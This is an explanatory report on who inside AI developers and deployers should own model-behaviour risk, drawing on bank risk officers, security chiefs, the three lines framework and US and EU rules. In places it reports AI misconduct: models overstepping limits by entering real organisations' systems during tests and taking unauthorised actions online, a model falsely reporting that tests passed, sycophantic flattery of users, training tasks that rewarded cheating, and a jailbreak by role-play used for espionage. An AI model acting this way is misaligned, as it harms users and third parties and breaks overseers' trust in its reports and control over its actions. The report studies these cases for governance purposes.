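# Where responsibility for model-behaviour risk should sit inside AI developers and deployers

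## Model-behaviour risk and the two executive roles that came before it

Model-behaviour risk is the risk of harm from what an artificial intelligence (AI) model itself says or does. A model may flatter its users, mislead them, or act without permission. The organisations that face this risk are developers, which train models, and deployers, which use models (usually someone else's) in their own products or operations. Someone in each has to decide whether a model is fit for use, and someone has to answer for the result, but often nobody has settled who. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) listed the researchers and engineers, the legal and compliance department, and the governance team as candidates.

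Companies have faced versions of this problem before. Banks created the chief risk officer (CRO), who oversees limits on the risks the rest of the bank takes. Companies of many kinds created the chief information security officer (CISO), who protects their data and systems. Experience with these two roles provides much of the evidence on where an officer responsible for model-behaviour risk should sit, whom they should report to and what powers they need.

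### What the term covers

In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT and made it markedly more flattering, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI later explained that its automated test results had generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the model before release had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy.

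Deception can be just as undramatic. Suppose a company asks a model to repair some software and run the tests, and the model reports that the tests passed when it never ran them. The company then ships broken software because it relied on the false report.

The clearest cases of models exceeding their permissions come from 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company's Claude models reached the internet during security tests and gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that a misconfigured test environment had given the models internet access, and that they ran without their usual cyber safeguards for the test. By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government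 body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

A security chief worries about who can get in, for instance to steal the model, whereas model-behaviour risk concerns what the model does with the access it has. Model-behaviour risk also goes beyond legal compliance, since a chatbot can flatter a user into a bad decision without breaking any law. Misuse differs too, because a person supplies the harmful aim. In September 2025, attackers used Anthropic's coding assistant for espionage against about 30 organisations, according to CircleID's *AI System Abused in China-Linked Cyberattack, Says Anthropic*. People set the operation's purpose, although some 80 to 90 per cent of it ran without direct human control.

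Real incidents cross these boundaries. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards partly by telling the model to play a cybersecurity employee, and a model's susceptibility to such a story is part of its behaviour. In the Anthropic tests, the faulty environment was an engineering problem, and what the models did once they were outside it was a behavioural one. If a company assigns such an incident entirely to its security chief, the behavioural part may go uninvestigated.

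### Doing the work and answering for it

In an invented example, a developer plans to release a new version of its assistant. Engineers train the model, run the tests and fix what they can. Doing this work is responsibility in the narrow sense. Two days before the release, a safety specialist reads the results and sees that in one trial conversation out of fifty the model agrees with a user who wants to stop taking prescribed medicine. The specialist advises a week's delay. The head of product weighs the advice but decides to go ahead, and will have to explain that decision to the chief executive if someone is harmed. This is accountability, and it makes the head of product the risk owner, the named person who decides to take a risk and answers for the result. Some months later, an internal auditor who had no part in the release checks whether the engineers ran the tests that company rules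 require and whether the specialist's advice reached the head of product.

Many people can share the work, but sharing accountability weakens it. If a committee of nine had voted for the release, each member could afterwards have blamed the other eight. If the company had given the specialist the right to block the release as well as advise against it, the specialist would have been partly accountable for letting it go ahead. Banks formalise this division of labour as the "three lines", in which the business owns its risks, a specialist function challenges the business, and internal audit checks both.

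### How banks came to have chief risk officers

In 1993 James Lam became chief risk officer (CRO) at GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric. According to Power (2005), in *Organizational responses to risk*, Lam is widely accepted as the first person to hold the title, and he took the idea from the chief information officer (CIO), the executive in charge of a company's computer systems. The new post gave one person oversight of many kinds of risk, where companies had often thought of risk management as buying insurance. Over the following decade a number of large companies created a CRO or equivalent post. Power describes these officers as internal regulators who had to compete for precedence with auditors, insurance specialists and credit controllers.

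Widespread failures of risk management helped to cause the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Schuett recounts that regulators then began to pay more attention to the CRO and the board's risk committee. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, had been pressing large banks to improve their risk governance since 2010, and in 2014 it turned that programme into formal written guidelines (OCC, 2025).

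The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, went further. Its March 2014 rule, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), requires any bank holding company (a company that owns banks) with assets of $50 billion or more to appoint a chief risk officer (CRO). Companies already that large in June 2014 had to comply from 1 January 2015. The CRO oversees company-wide risk limits and the testing of controls, and must report weaknesses to the board's risk committee. The CRO reports directly to both that committee and the chief executive. The CRO's pay and other incentives must be consistent with an objective assessment of the company's risks.

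In November 2019 the Federal Reserve published an amendment that divided the rule by company size. Both parts still require companies to have a CRO. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk Committee Requirement for Bank Holding Companies* (2023) covers those with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets, and its *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies* (current to July 2026) covers larger ones.

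Regulators have since moved to apply the stricter standards to fewer banks. In December 2025 the OCC proposed raising the threshold for its guidelines from $50 billion to $700 billion, to reduce the regulatory burden and concentrate on the banks that pose the greatest risk. Berry (2026) reported in October, in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*, that the Federal Reserve also plans to raise the size at which tougher standards begin.

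### How companies came to have security chiefs

The role of chief information security officer (CISO) began after a theft from the American bank Citicorp. In June 1994 the bank discovered that intruders had broken into its electronic funds transfer system. SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations* says they moved about $11 million, while ISC2's *First CISO Steve Katz Passes Away* (2023) gives the figure as $10 million. The bank ultimately lost only $400,000, but the theft was about to become public, and the board told the chief executive to find a security executive. In 1995 Citicorp hired Steve Katz, who is generally regarded as the first person to hold the title of CISO. Katz told SecurityWeek that he would have preferred "Chief Information Risk Officer", because the job was about business risk.

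The CISO post spread slowly. *The Chief Information Security Officer* (Karanja and Rosso, 2017) cites a 2014 survey by the accounting firm PwC in which only 28 per cent of companies had a CISO. A legal duty to appoint one came later than the equivalent for CROs, and it came from New York State. The state adopted a cybersecurity regulation for the financial firms it licenses on 1 March 2017 and amended it on 1 November 2023. Each firm must name a qualified person as CISO, who must report in writing to the firm's senior governing body at least once a year (New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, 2023). The regulation was the first of its kind in the country. It became the model for the Safeguards Rule of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and for model laws covering insurers and non-bank financial firms, according to *Amended Cybersecurity Regulation* (Privacy Security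 Academy, 2024).

The New York text lets a firm use a CISO who works for an outside provider. The firm remains responsible for compliance and must name a senior member of its own staff to direct and oversee the provider, according to the earlier text in Proteus Cyber's *Chief Information Security Officer*. Most companies that use AI models buy them from a developer, so they will also face the question of who is responsible for work done by an outside provider.

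### What an organisation has to decide

Katz told SecurityWeek a story, possibly apocryphal, about a dispute with a CIO who was his boss. The CIO wanted to install a new system, but Katz said the business risk was too great. When the CIO threatened to fire him, Katz replied that he would speak to the board first, and the CIO would then have to explain to the directors why he had refused Katz's advice.

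This quarrel involved most of the choices a company faces in designing such a post. The company had to settle whether the risk of the new system belonged to the CIO who wanted it or the officer who opposed it. Katz reported to the man whose project he was judging. An officer's rank affects whether an objection carries weight, and his budget determines whether he can pay for tests to support it. At Citicorp, Katz built a team of around 600 full-time and part-time staff. An officer who deals with AI models also needs a budget for the computing power to test them. Katz could object to the installation but apparently had no authority to stop it, and he had no protection from dismissal. His only recourse was the board, which can help such an officer only if directors, and the auditors who report to them, can check what management tells them.

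The choices affect one another. An officer who can stop a release may hesitate to do so against the wishes of the person who sets their pay, and reporting directly to the board helps little if the chief executive can dismiss the officer before the next board meeting.

### How to read the evidence

Karanja and Rosso report that the American retailers Target and Neiman Marcus each hired their first CISO after intruders had stolen customers' card details. A researcher comparing companies with and without a CISO would count both retailers as having a CISO and a breach, and might wrongly conclude that CISOs make breaches more likely. This misleading correlation is a selection effect, which arises because organisations choose their structure in response to their risks. Selection effects can also make a structure look more effective than it is. A cautious bank may appoint a powerful CRO and also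 make cautious loans, and the loans might have done just as well without the CRO.

Selection also affects comparisons between reporting lines. Karanja and Rosso studied firms that hired a CISO between 2010 and 2014 and found that people in newly created posts tended to report to the chief executive, while those who replaced an earlier CISO tended to report to the CIO. Anyone who compares the two reporting lines is therefore partly comparing new posts with existing ones.

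Much of the research on security chiefs also draws on very few people. Among the studies that Karanja and Rosso reviewed, one is based on interviews with five CISOs and another on twenty-one security executives at eleven organisations. Such interviews are useful for learning how an officer loses an argument, but they cannot show how often this happens.

Another weakness of case reports is that their writers know how the story ended. The unease of OpenAI's testers stands out because the update failed. On the day he read the company's account, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that the biggest miss was letting automated tests and user trials overrule the testers' impressions. He may well be right, but it would help to know how often testers feel uneasy about a model that then causes no trouble. Companies also write many of these reports about themselves and choose what to include.

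Only a few studies isolate a cause. As Schuett points out, researchers cannot feasibly run randomised trials on how companies organise themselves. The next best thing is to study a change that companies did not choose, such as a law that forces some of them to create a post and exempts similar ones. The Federal Reserve's threshold offers an imperfect comparison of this sort. In 2015 the rule required a CRO at banks slightly above $50 billion but not at those slightly below. However, the larger banks came under new rules the same day on liquidity, meaning the cash they can raise at short notice. If they became safer, the liquidity rules might be the reason.

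### Where the comparison may fail

In banks, security departments and AI developers, the people who gain from going ahead also hold most of the information, and anyone who objects may depend on them for pay and promotion. This shared incentive problem is the reason to expect lessons from one to apply to another, although the hazards differ a good deal.

Losses from model behaviour are harder to measure. A bank can eventually count a bad loan in money, and Target could report that its breach had cost it $148 million. Nobody can add up the effects of a flattering chatbot on hundreds of millions of users, some of whom liked the flattery. Even the number of incidents is uncertain. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 test transcripts but missed another set in which the models had also had internet access, and that set contained the fourth incident, from January 2026. An officer in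 charge of model behaviour has no unit comparable to the dollar limit that a CRO can set for a trading desk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus, because the technology changes so fast. It adds that some of the safety practices now emerging at developers fit badly with established risk management or may even undermine it. A developer that copied a bank's organisation chart would still lack much of the method that a bank's risk department relies on.

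At a developer, the risk arises in research. Schuett writes that findings from other industries may not carry over to AI companies, partly because research has special weight there and partly because a general-purpose technology poses such a broad range of risks. The incidents of 2026 support his point about research. Claude models entered other organisations' systems during tests, and an officer whose authority began at the release decision would have had no say over those tests.

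Model behaviour can also change too quickly for routine reporting to catch. The Federal Reserve requires a bank's risk committee to meet at least once a quarter, and New York asks for a written report once a year. OpenAI released its flattering update and began to withdraw it in less than a week. Both sets of rules provide for quicker action on serious problems, but someone must first recognise a problem as serious, and OpenAI's tests looked good before this release.

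## Who owns the risk: the people who build or the people who check

The three lines framework makes the people closest to a risk responsible for it, because they know the most about it and decide whether to take it. If a bank's loan goes bad, the department that lent the money is responsible, even though a risk officer set the limit on such loans.

The framework's origins are unclear. Schuett dates its first explicit mention to around 2003 and says it became much more popular after the financial crisis. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75 per cent of those who knew the framework said their organisation followed it. In a 2021 survey of chief auditors in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, the figure was 96 per cent for financial institutions.

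### What each line does

The first line runs the business. Its managers have to identify what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how serious each problem is, reduce the risk to an acceptable level and tell the board how much remains. They also have to comply with the law.

The second line consists of specialists, such as risk managers and lawyers, who draft policies, train staff and supply knowledge that the first line lacks. They also monitor the first line's precautions and object when these fail. In a bank, the chief risk officer heads the second line.

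Internal audit, the third line, reports on the first two directly to the board, so directors do not have to rely on what executives tell them.

A department's duties, rather than its name, determine which line it belongs to. Schuett points out that lawyers who only write opinions are in the second line, while lawyers responsible for making sure the company complies are in the first.

### The three lines at an AI developer

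Schuett's proposal for AI companies first assigns responsibility for risk to the people who build. At a large technology company, the lowest-level risk owner is the manager in charge of an AI product. If AI is only one part of the product, the owner is whoever leads that part, such as the research lead for WaveNet, a speech-generating model that Google built into its Assistant. At a smaller research lab, the owner is the senior researcher who runs a project. Middle managers are responsible at the next level, and an executive is responsible at the top, perhaps the chief technology officer for products or the chief scientific officer for research. Schuett advises against splitting the top-level responsibility between executives, mainly because this can dilute it.

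The second line would be the risk management team and the legal and compliance team. A chief risk officer (CRO) would be the single person accountable for the process of managing risk, but not for the risks themselves. When OpenAI released an update in April 2025 that made its model flatter users, the executive in charge of the product would, under this division, have been accountable for the release, and a CRO for the lack of any test for sycophancy in the release process.

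More surprisingly, Schuett places safety researchers in the first line. In the sample organisation chart, the head of alignment, whose team works on making models behave as intended, reports to the chief scientific officer. Schuett thinks companies should arguably avoid giving second-line duties to their safety, ethics and policy teams, which rarely consider themselves responsible for risk management. Another reason to keep the roles apart is that a team that trains a model to be more honest would be judging its own work if it also decided whether the model was honest enough.

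The drawback is that a developer's best judges of model behaviour tend to work in research. A risk team without such people may not understand the results it is supposed to challenge. A developer that follows Schuett's chart would have to move some of these researchers to the second line, or the second line would accept the first line's findings without properly checking them.

In 2023, Schuett found no public sign that the big technology companies or the smaller labs had adopted the three lines of defence, although the big companies all seemed to have internal audit departments. Parts of the idea have since appeared without the name, such as OpenAI's rule that leaders are responsible for their training runs.

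### Objections and replies

Most of the criticism comes from finance. Arndorfer and Minto, whose 2015 paper Schuett summarises, argued that first-line managers have usually had stronger incentives to make profits than to reduce risks. They also argued that second-line staff are too close to the profit-seekers, can pick up their appetite for risk, and often lack the skill to challenge the business. Other critics object to the cost and bureaucracy of extra layers. A risk officer may also fail to realise that they see only what the business chooses to show them. At a developer, this could happen to a risk team that reads the research team's summary of test results.

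Another complaint is that the three lines create false comfort, because people in each line can relax knowing that the other two exist. Davies and Zhivitskaya, two scholars of bank regulation whom Schuett quotes, wrote that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is".

Schuett takes these criticisms seriously but does not think they discredit the framework as a whole. Without a clear assignment of duties, two teams can each assume that the other has dealt with a risk. Writing the duties down should reveal at least some of these gaps. One objection is that able and willing people matter more than structure, and Schuett replies that a company needs both. Some critics would rather add lines, such as a fourth for regulators and external auditors, but this might only make the framework harder to follow.

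Supporters of the three lines framework can blame a failure on poor implementation, and there is little evidence to settle whether they are right. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the framework reduces risk. The nearest was a study of Denmark's 500 largest companies, which linked closer adherence to first- and second-line practices with better financial performance. But a company can perform well financially while exposing the public to serious harm.

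The boundary between owning risk and checking it can also shift over time. Mikes, who studied how risk departments work, observed that risk experts sometimes try to expand their authority and responsibility and sometimes try to limit them. Experts who expand their role may end up making business decisions, while those who limit it may produce careful measurements and leave others to act on them.

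### When banks appointed chief risk officers

After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 to restrain corporate wrongdoing and excessive risk-taking. Many commercial banks responded by appointing chief risk officers (CROs), according to UC Irvine's *Be Careful What You Regulate* (2015), a summary of a talk by the sociologist Frank Dobbin. The banks' holdings of new derivatives, many of them complex and untested, then rose sharply. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as whether a borrower defaults.

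*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) studied derivatives use at the 157 largest US banks to see whether the new chief risk officers (CROs) had contributed to the rise. Banks with a CRO were far more likely to be overexposed to the riskiest new types of derivatives, according to Ncontracts' *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017). This evidence is observational, since the banks themselves had decided whether to appoint a CRO.

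The three sociologists proposed two explanations. One is that the CROs arrived intending to maximise risk-adjusted returns, the profit a bank earns for a given amount of risk. Pernell said in an American Sociological Association press release that the officers rebranded themselves. They came to see the bank's financial cushions as a margin for error that did nothing for shareholders, and derivatives as a way to raise risk to the most the limits allowed.

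The other explanation is what psychologists call "moral licensing", the tendency of people who have done something responsible to feel freer to behave less responsibly afterwards. Once a bank had visibly addressed risk by appointing a CRO, its other managers may have become less careful, which would have weakened the first line while the bank was strengthening the second.

The same pattern could have other causes. A bank that already planned to trade more derivatives had a good reason to hire a CRO, so the plan may have led to the appointment. Pressure from the bank's leaders or investors may also have driven both. *The Rise of Risky Derivatives* (Dobbin, 2016), an earlier version of the research, emphasised chief executives and fund managers as other powerful groups that influenced the outcome. Derivatives are also an imperfect measure of risk, because a bank can use them to hedge against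 losses as well as to speculate.

Pernell told the University of Toronto that hiring chief risk officers led to more of the risky behaviour that helped cause the 2008 crash. The study cannot fully support that causal claim, but it undermines the assumption that appointing a senior risk officer necessarily makes an organisation more cautious.

The two explanations also call for different remedies. If managers relaxed because someone else seemed to be in charge of risk, a developer that appoints a head of AI safety should tell its research and product executives that they still own what their models do. If the CROs themselves pushed for more risk, this reminder would achieve little, and the developer should look at what it hires and rewards its head of AI safety to do.

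### Both lines at Credit Suisse

Archegos Capital Management invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. Credit Suisse financed its trades and held collateral against possible losses. In March 2021 Archegos defaulted, and the bank lost about $5.5 billion. Its board appointed four directors to review what had happened and hired the law firm Paul, Weiss (2021), which conducted more than 80 interviews over three months.

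The lawyers found no evidence of fraud at Credit Suisse. They wrote that the "Archegos risks were identified and were conspicuous," as quoted in Axios' *How Credit Suisse failed at basic risk management* (2021). Axios lists seven units with staff assigned to watch for this kind of risk, including a credit risk department, a counterparty oversight committee and a risk team for Prime Services, the business that dealt with Archegos. Yet both business and risk staff repeatedly failed to act decisively. Bloomberg reported that the bank returned $2.4 billion of collateral to Archegos in the days before the collapse.

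Ownership was unclear in the first line because two people jointly headed the business and each believed the other ran the part that dealt with Archegos, according to Euromoney's *Unpacking the report on Credit Suisse’s Archegos disaster*. This clearly illustrates Schuett's warning about splitting responsibility between executives. The business also feared losing the client more than the risks the client brought.

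The second line had the information but did not press its case. Euromoney describes a risk department that was not tough enough and enabled bad practice. The bank's chief executive, Thomas Gottstein, also said that some experienced people had left both the first and second lines, although he did not consider this the main cause (Fortune, 2021). *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess* (Risk.net) adds that Archegos persistently breached its risk limits. A committee was supposed to pass important risk information up to the executive board but failed to do so in this case, and the article criticises the lawyers' report for never mentioning it.

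The bank held people accountable only after the loss. According to Bloomberg, it removed nine executives, punished 23 people in all and recovered about $70 million in pay.

Other banks dealt with Archegos and lost far less, and they probably had much the same three lines of defence on paper. Still, the case suggests that a warning needs to lead to a decision. When a client breaches a limit, a named person should have to reduce the exposure or accept the excess in writing by a set date. A developer could treat a failed behaviour test the same way.

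### What the EU, California and New York require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes close to writing the three lines into the rules for AI developers. The code, published in July 2025, is voluntary and gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter concerns only the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. In that chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, divide responsibility for large-scale risks into four roles:

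- **Oversight:** a board committee or another independent body supervises how the company manages the risks.
- **Ownership:** the executives who run activities such as research and product development manage the risks that those activities create.
- **Support and monitoring:** an executive such as a CRO helps the owners and checks on them, and must not also run research or product development.
- **Assurance:** internal auditors, and outside ones where appropriate, tell the oversight body whether the arrangements are adequate.

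The last three roles correspond to the three lines, with the board above them. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, explains that developers distribute the roles over five levels of the organisation, beginning with the board and then executive management. The code therefore assigns ownership of the risk to the executives in charge of building.

California requires much less. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), signed in September 2025, applies mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with very large amounts of computing power. Each must publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover "internal governance practices" that ensure the company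 follows its own procedures, but the company does not have to name anyone as responsible. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law with ten principles, including accountability and governance, and found only partial or vague alignment.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went through three versions, starting with a stricter approach than California's and then largely adopting California's. The bill introduced in March 2025, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for ensuring compliance. It would also have required an outside auditor to assess each year whether the company had really empowered those people. By the time the governor signed the act in December 2025, legislators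 had dropped the audit but kept the designated personnel, as the text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) confirms.

Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the act on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected that it imposed broad duties without being specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new text repeals the earlier one and no longer mentions senior personnel (New York State Senate, 2026). Developers must describe their internal governance practices, a requirement worded nearly the same as California's. They must also give the state the names of three contacts, whose only duty is to receive inquiries.

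| Text | Whom the developer must name | Outside check on that person | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, signed September 2025 | Nobody | None | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, introduced March 2025 | Senior personnel responsible for compliance | Annual audit | 5% of the cost of computing power used in training, then 15% |
| RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | Senior personnel responsible for compliance | None | $10 million, then $30 million |
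| RAISE Act, amended March 2026 | Contacts who receive inquiries | None | $1 million, then $3 million |

The change may matter less than it seems, because a person responsible for compliance does not necessarily own the risk. A company could have satisfied the December version by naming a senior lawyer who had no say over training or release. Even so, the attorney general would have had somebody to ask. Financial firms licensed in New York must name a CISO, but developers of highly capable AI models do not have to name anyone responsible for what their models do.

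Both states can fine a developer for failing to follow its own published framework. If a company chooses to name a risk owner in that document, it must keep to that arrangement. This gives the laws some force over governance, but it also gives a cautious legal department a reason to keep the description vague. Since both laws deal with catastrophic risk, they usually won't cover everyday model failures such as flattery or a false report about software tests.

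### Who owned Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's security tests raise two questions of ownership: who was responsible for the faulty test environments, and who was responsible for what the Claude models did after they reached real organisations' systems. Different people were in a position to prevent each problem.

An outside company, Irregular, had built the environments. Anthropic supplied the instructions, which told the models they had no internet access. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies and said neither had been aware of it. This resembles the gaps that worry Schuett, except that it lay between two organisations.

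By Schuett's reasoning, whoever ran the testing programme at Anthropic owned the environments and was responsible for putting a powerful model into a space that somebody else had built. Irregular could do the work without taking over the accountability, just as a New York financial firm remains responsible when it hires an outside CISO. Anthropic similarly wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It also referred to its blameless postmortem culture, in which staff study an accident without assigning fault so that people will speak openly. A blameless review can still identify an owner, but neither Anthropic's July account nor its August one names an executive who answered for the test environments.

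Who was responsible for the models' conduct depended on what had caused the incidents, and Anthropic changed its view of the cause. In July, it judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It withdrew that judgement in September, after rerunning parts of the tests with altered evidence. It concluded that the models had tended to explain away signs that the systems were real, and had been willing to cause harm to finish the task. It also said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' statements about their own beliefs.

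Under the July diagnosis, the problem belonged mainly to the people who build and secure test environments. Under the September diagnosis, it also belonged to the people who train the models and whoever had approved their use. Anthropic had described milder forms of both behaviours in earlier reports on its models, so somebody had already decided, explicitly or by default, to tolerate them. That person is the natural risk owner for the models' conduct.

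Checks inside the training process had problems too. Anthropic trains its models partly in simulated tasks, some of which contain flaws that reward cheating. In April 2026 it froze changes to the tasks for about a month, asking the staff who owned them to test and repair them while other teams rebuilt the review system. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, and flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. As at Credit Suisse, people did not always act on the warnings they received. The reviewers had a harder job, though, because some of the warnings really were false and the company was producing new tasks faster than it could vet them.

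The tests also show why it is hard to sort AI staff into builders and checkers. They created a danger of their own, even though people who test a model for dangerous abilities seem to belong with the checkers. Anthropic admitted that its work on monitoring and containment had not covered evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. It has since asked outside testers who work with unreleased models under reduced safeguards to verify before each evaluation that the environment is properly isolated, and to monitor the model as it runs. An evaluation team that switches off a model's safeguards is in the first line during the test, so it needs a risk owner and somebody outside the team to check its precautions.

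## What evidence from banks and security says about reporting lines

When the person who checks an evaluation team's precautions objects, whether anyone senior hears about it can depend on who that person reports to. An officer's reporting line determines who can hire, instruct, appraise and dismiss them. It may run to an executive, the board or both. Banks and security departments have tried most of these arrangements, but research on the results is limited.

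### What a reporting line changes

A reporting line affects what information reaches senior managers, who can edit it first and who appraises the person who sent it. Suppose a tester at an AI developer finds that a new model sometimes claims to have finished work it never did. The tester reports to the head of research, who writes a weekly summary for the chief executive. The head of research may leave the finding out because the engineers expect to fix the problem by Friday, or may write only that "some reliability issues remain". The head of research also appraises the tester at the end of the year, so the tester may learn to soften such findings before sending them.

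If the tester reports to the chief executive instead, the head of research can no longer edit the finding, but the chief executive may want the release just as much. Reporting to the board bypasses the chief executive too, but directors meet only a few times a year and usually know much less about the models. A tester who leaves the research department may also hear less about what the researchers are doing.

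Karanja and Rosso describe the same problem in security. A chief information security officer (CISO) who reports to the chief information officer (CIO) may hesitate to disclose flaws that make the CIO look bad. Senior managers may then learn of a weakness only after someone has exploited it. Karanja and Rosso present this as a possible conflict of interest and did not measure how often it occurs.

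An officer can brief the board without reporting to it. Georgia CEO's *New Report Reveals Key Gaps in Board-CISO Strategic Dialogue on Cyber Risks* (2026) describes a survey in which 95 per cent of CISOs gave their boards regular updates, although many boards did little more than listen. A CISO who briefs directors every quarter can still depend on the CIO for a pay rise, and the CIO may well see the slides before the board does.

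### Bank shares in the financial crisis

The main evidence for a reporting line to the board comes from the 2007–2008 crisis. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, examined whether US banks did better when their chief risk officer (CRO) had more power. They recorded how 372 banks were organised in 2006, the last full year before the crisis, and compared the banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008, allowing for differences in size, capital, lending and other characteristics. The average bank's shareholders lost 38 per cent over that period.

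Across the 372 banks, having a CRO on the executive board made no significant difference to returns. Neither did having a risk committee.

Aebi and colleagues had to study reporting lines in a much smaller sample of 85 banks, mostly large ones, because only those disclosed enough about their risk management. The chief risk officer reported directly to the board at seven of them and to the chief executive at six.

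Returns were 24 to 33 percentage points higher at banks where the CRO reported to the board, and 28 to 37 points lower where the CRO reported to the chief executive, depending on which other characteristics the researchers allowed for. Shareholders in the average bank among the 85 lost 26 per cent, so even the smallest of these estimates is nearly as large as the average loss. Return on equity, which here means two years' profit as a share of the bank's book value, was also 7 to 10 points higher where the CRO reported to the board and 12 to 17 points lower where the CRO reported to the chief executive.

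These estimates are averages over only six or seven banks, so one bank that did unusually well or badly for an unrelated reason could noticeably shift them.

The study uses reporting lines from 2006, so a bank's losses in the crisis cannot have caused them. Aebi and colleagues also adjusted for how each bank's shares performed in the market turmoil of 1998, because banks that did badly in 1998 tended to do badly again in the crisis. This adjustment should remove some of the effect of a bank's long-standing appetite for risk, and the differences between reporting lines remained after it.

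Even so, the result is a correlation. Aebi and colleagues acknowledged that an unmeasured characteristic might explain both the reporting line and the returns, and that they had no statistical method to rule this out. A cautious board, for example, might ask the CRO to report to it and also tell managers to avoid risky mortgages.

The comparison group makes the result harder to interpret. Most of the 85 banks had neither of the two reporting lines. In their 2010 draft, Aebi and colleagues noted that the vast majority of banks before the crisis had no CRO, only a head of risk who usually reported to the chief financial officer (CFO) and had no influence on strategy. If an officer's power protects a bank, banks with a CRO just below the chief executive should have done better than banks with a head of risk under the CFO, but the estimates suggest they did worse.

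Aebi and colleagues attribute the poor results of banks whose CRO reported to the chief executive to chief executives caring more about growth than risk. But in their draft they suspect CFOs of the same bias, so this does not explain why banks with a weaker risk officer did better. The banks taking the most risk may also have been the ones that felt they needed a CRO close to the chief executive.

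It is also unclear what reporting to the board meant in practice. At 42 of the 55 banks for which this information was available, the chief executive also chaired the board, so a CRO who reported to the board could still face a meeting run by the chief executive. Gontarek and Belghitar (2020) found in *CEO chairman controversy* that banks whose chief executive also chaired the board took more risk.

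Aebi and colleagues concluded that the CRO should rank level with the chief executive, and that ideally both should report to the board. This goes further than the Federal Reserve's later rule, under which the CRO reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Aebi and colleagues accepted that a bank organised their way might earn less in normal years. A board might therefore find it hardest to defend a strict CRO during a boom, when the bank is building up the risks that cause later losses.

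### Goldman Sachs and the move towards the chief executive

According to Davies's *Reporting for duty*, CROs at the major US firms had traditionally reported to the chief operating officer, the CFO or the company president. During the crisis, Bank of America, Citi, JP Morgan, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley moved them directly under the chief executive. Later results from Aebi and colleagues suggest this was the wrong direction. Lehman collapsed in September 2008, but it had made the change so recently that its collapse is little evidence of whether the new reporting line could have worked.

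Goldman Sachs did not fit the theory that a CRO needs a short reporting line to the top. Its head of risk reported to the CFO, yet when Davies wrote, the bank had written down only $3 billion on its subprime mortgage investments, considerably less than most of its Wall Street peers. David Viniar, the CFO, said the bank's approach relied on putting the right people in the right jobs and keeping traders, controllers, risk managers and senior management in constant discussion. He added that the traders best at managing risk tended to reach the top of the firm.

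If that account is right, much of Goldman's caution came from the people who took the risks, and the head of risk had less need of a powerful boss. But the explanation is the company's own, and the size of a bank's write-downs also depends on how many mortgages it bought and when it sold them. Goldman avoided the worst losses with its head of risk reporting to the CFO, but one bank's experience is not enough to establish that this arrangement helped.

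Two chief risk officers (CROs) valued taking part in executive decisions but disagreed about whether this depended on whom they reported to. Carl-Johan Granvik, the CRO of the Nordic bank Nordea, reported to the chief executive and told Davies that this gave him a seat in all the essential meetings. He thought it would be harder to state his case from two or three ranks lower. The CRO of a large London-based bank, who reported to the finance director, called the reporting line "largely irrelevant" as long as the CRO sat on the management board and colleagues took the CRO's views into account.

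### When the law required a chief risk officer

*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) provides stronger evidence on cause. It studies the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law behind the Federal Reserve's CRO rule, using data on 94 US banks from 2005 to 2015. It compares banks that the law forced to appoint a CRO or set up a risk committee with banks that already had them in 2010. Both groups had to follow the act's other new rules, which should have affected them in roughly the same way. The comparison therefore avoids much of the confusion from the liquidity rules introduced at the same time.

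The researchers measured risk by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day and by its average return on the worst 5 per cent of days. Requiring a risk committee had no effect, and there was weak evidence that requiring a chief risk officer made banks riskier. In a second test, the researchers compared banks just above the $50 billion threshold with banks just below it and found no effect. Bank risk did fall after Congress passed the act, but the new officers and committees did not explain the fall.

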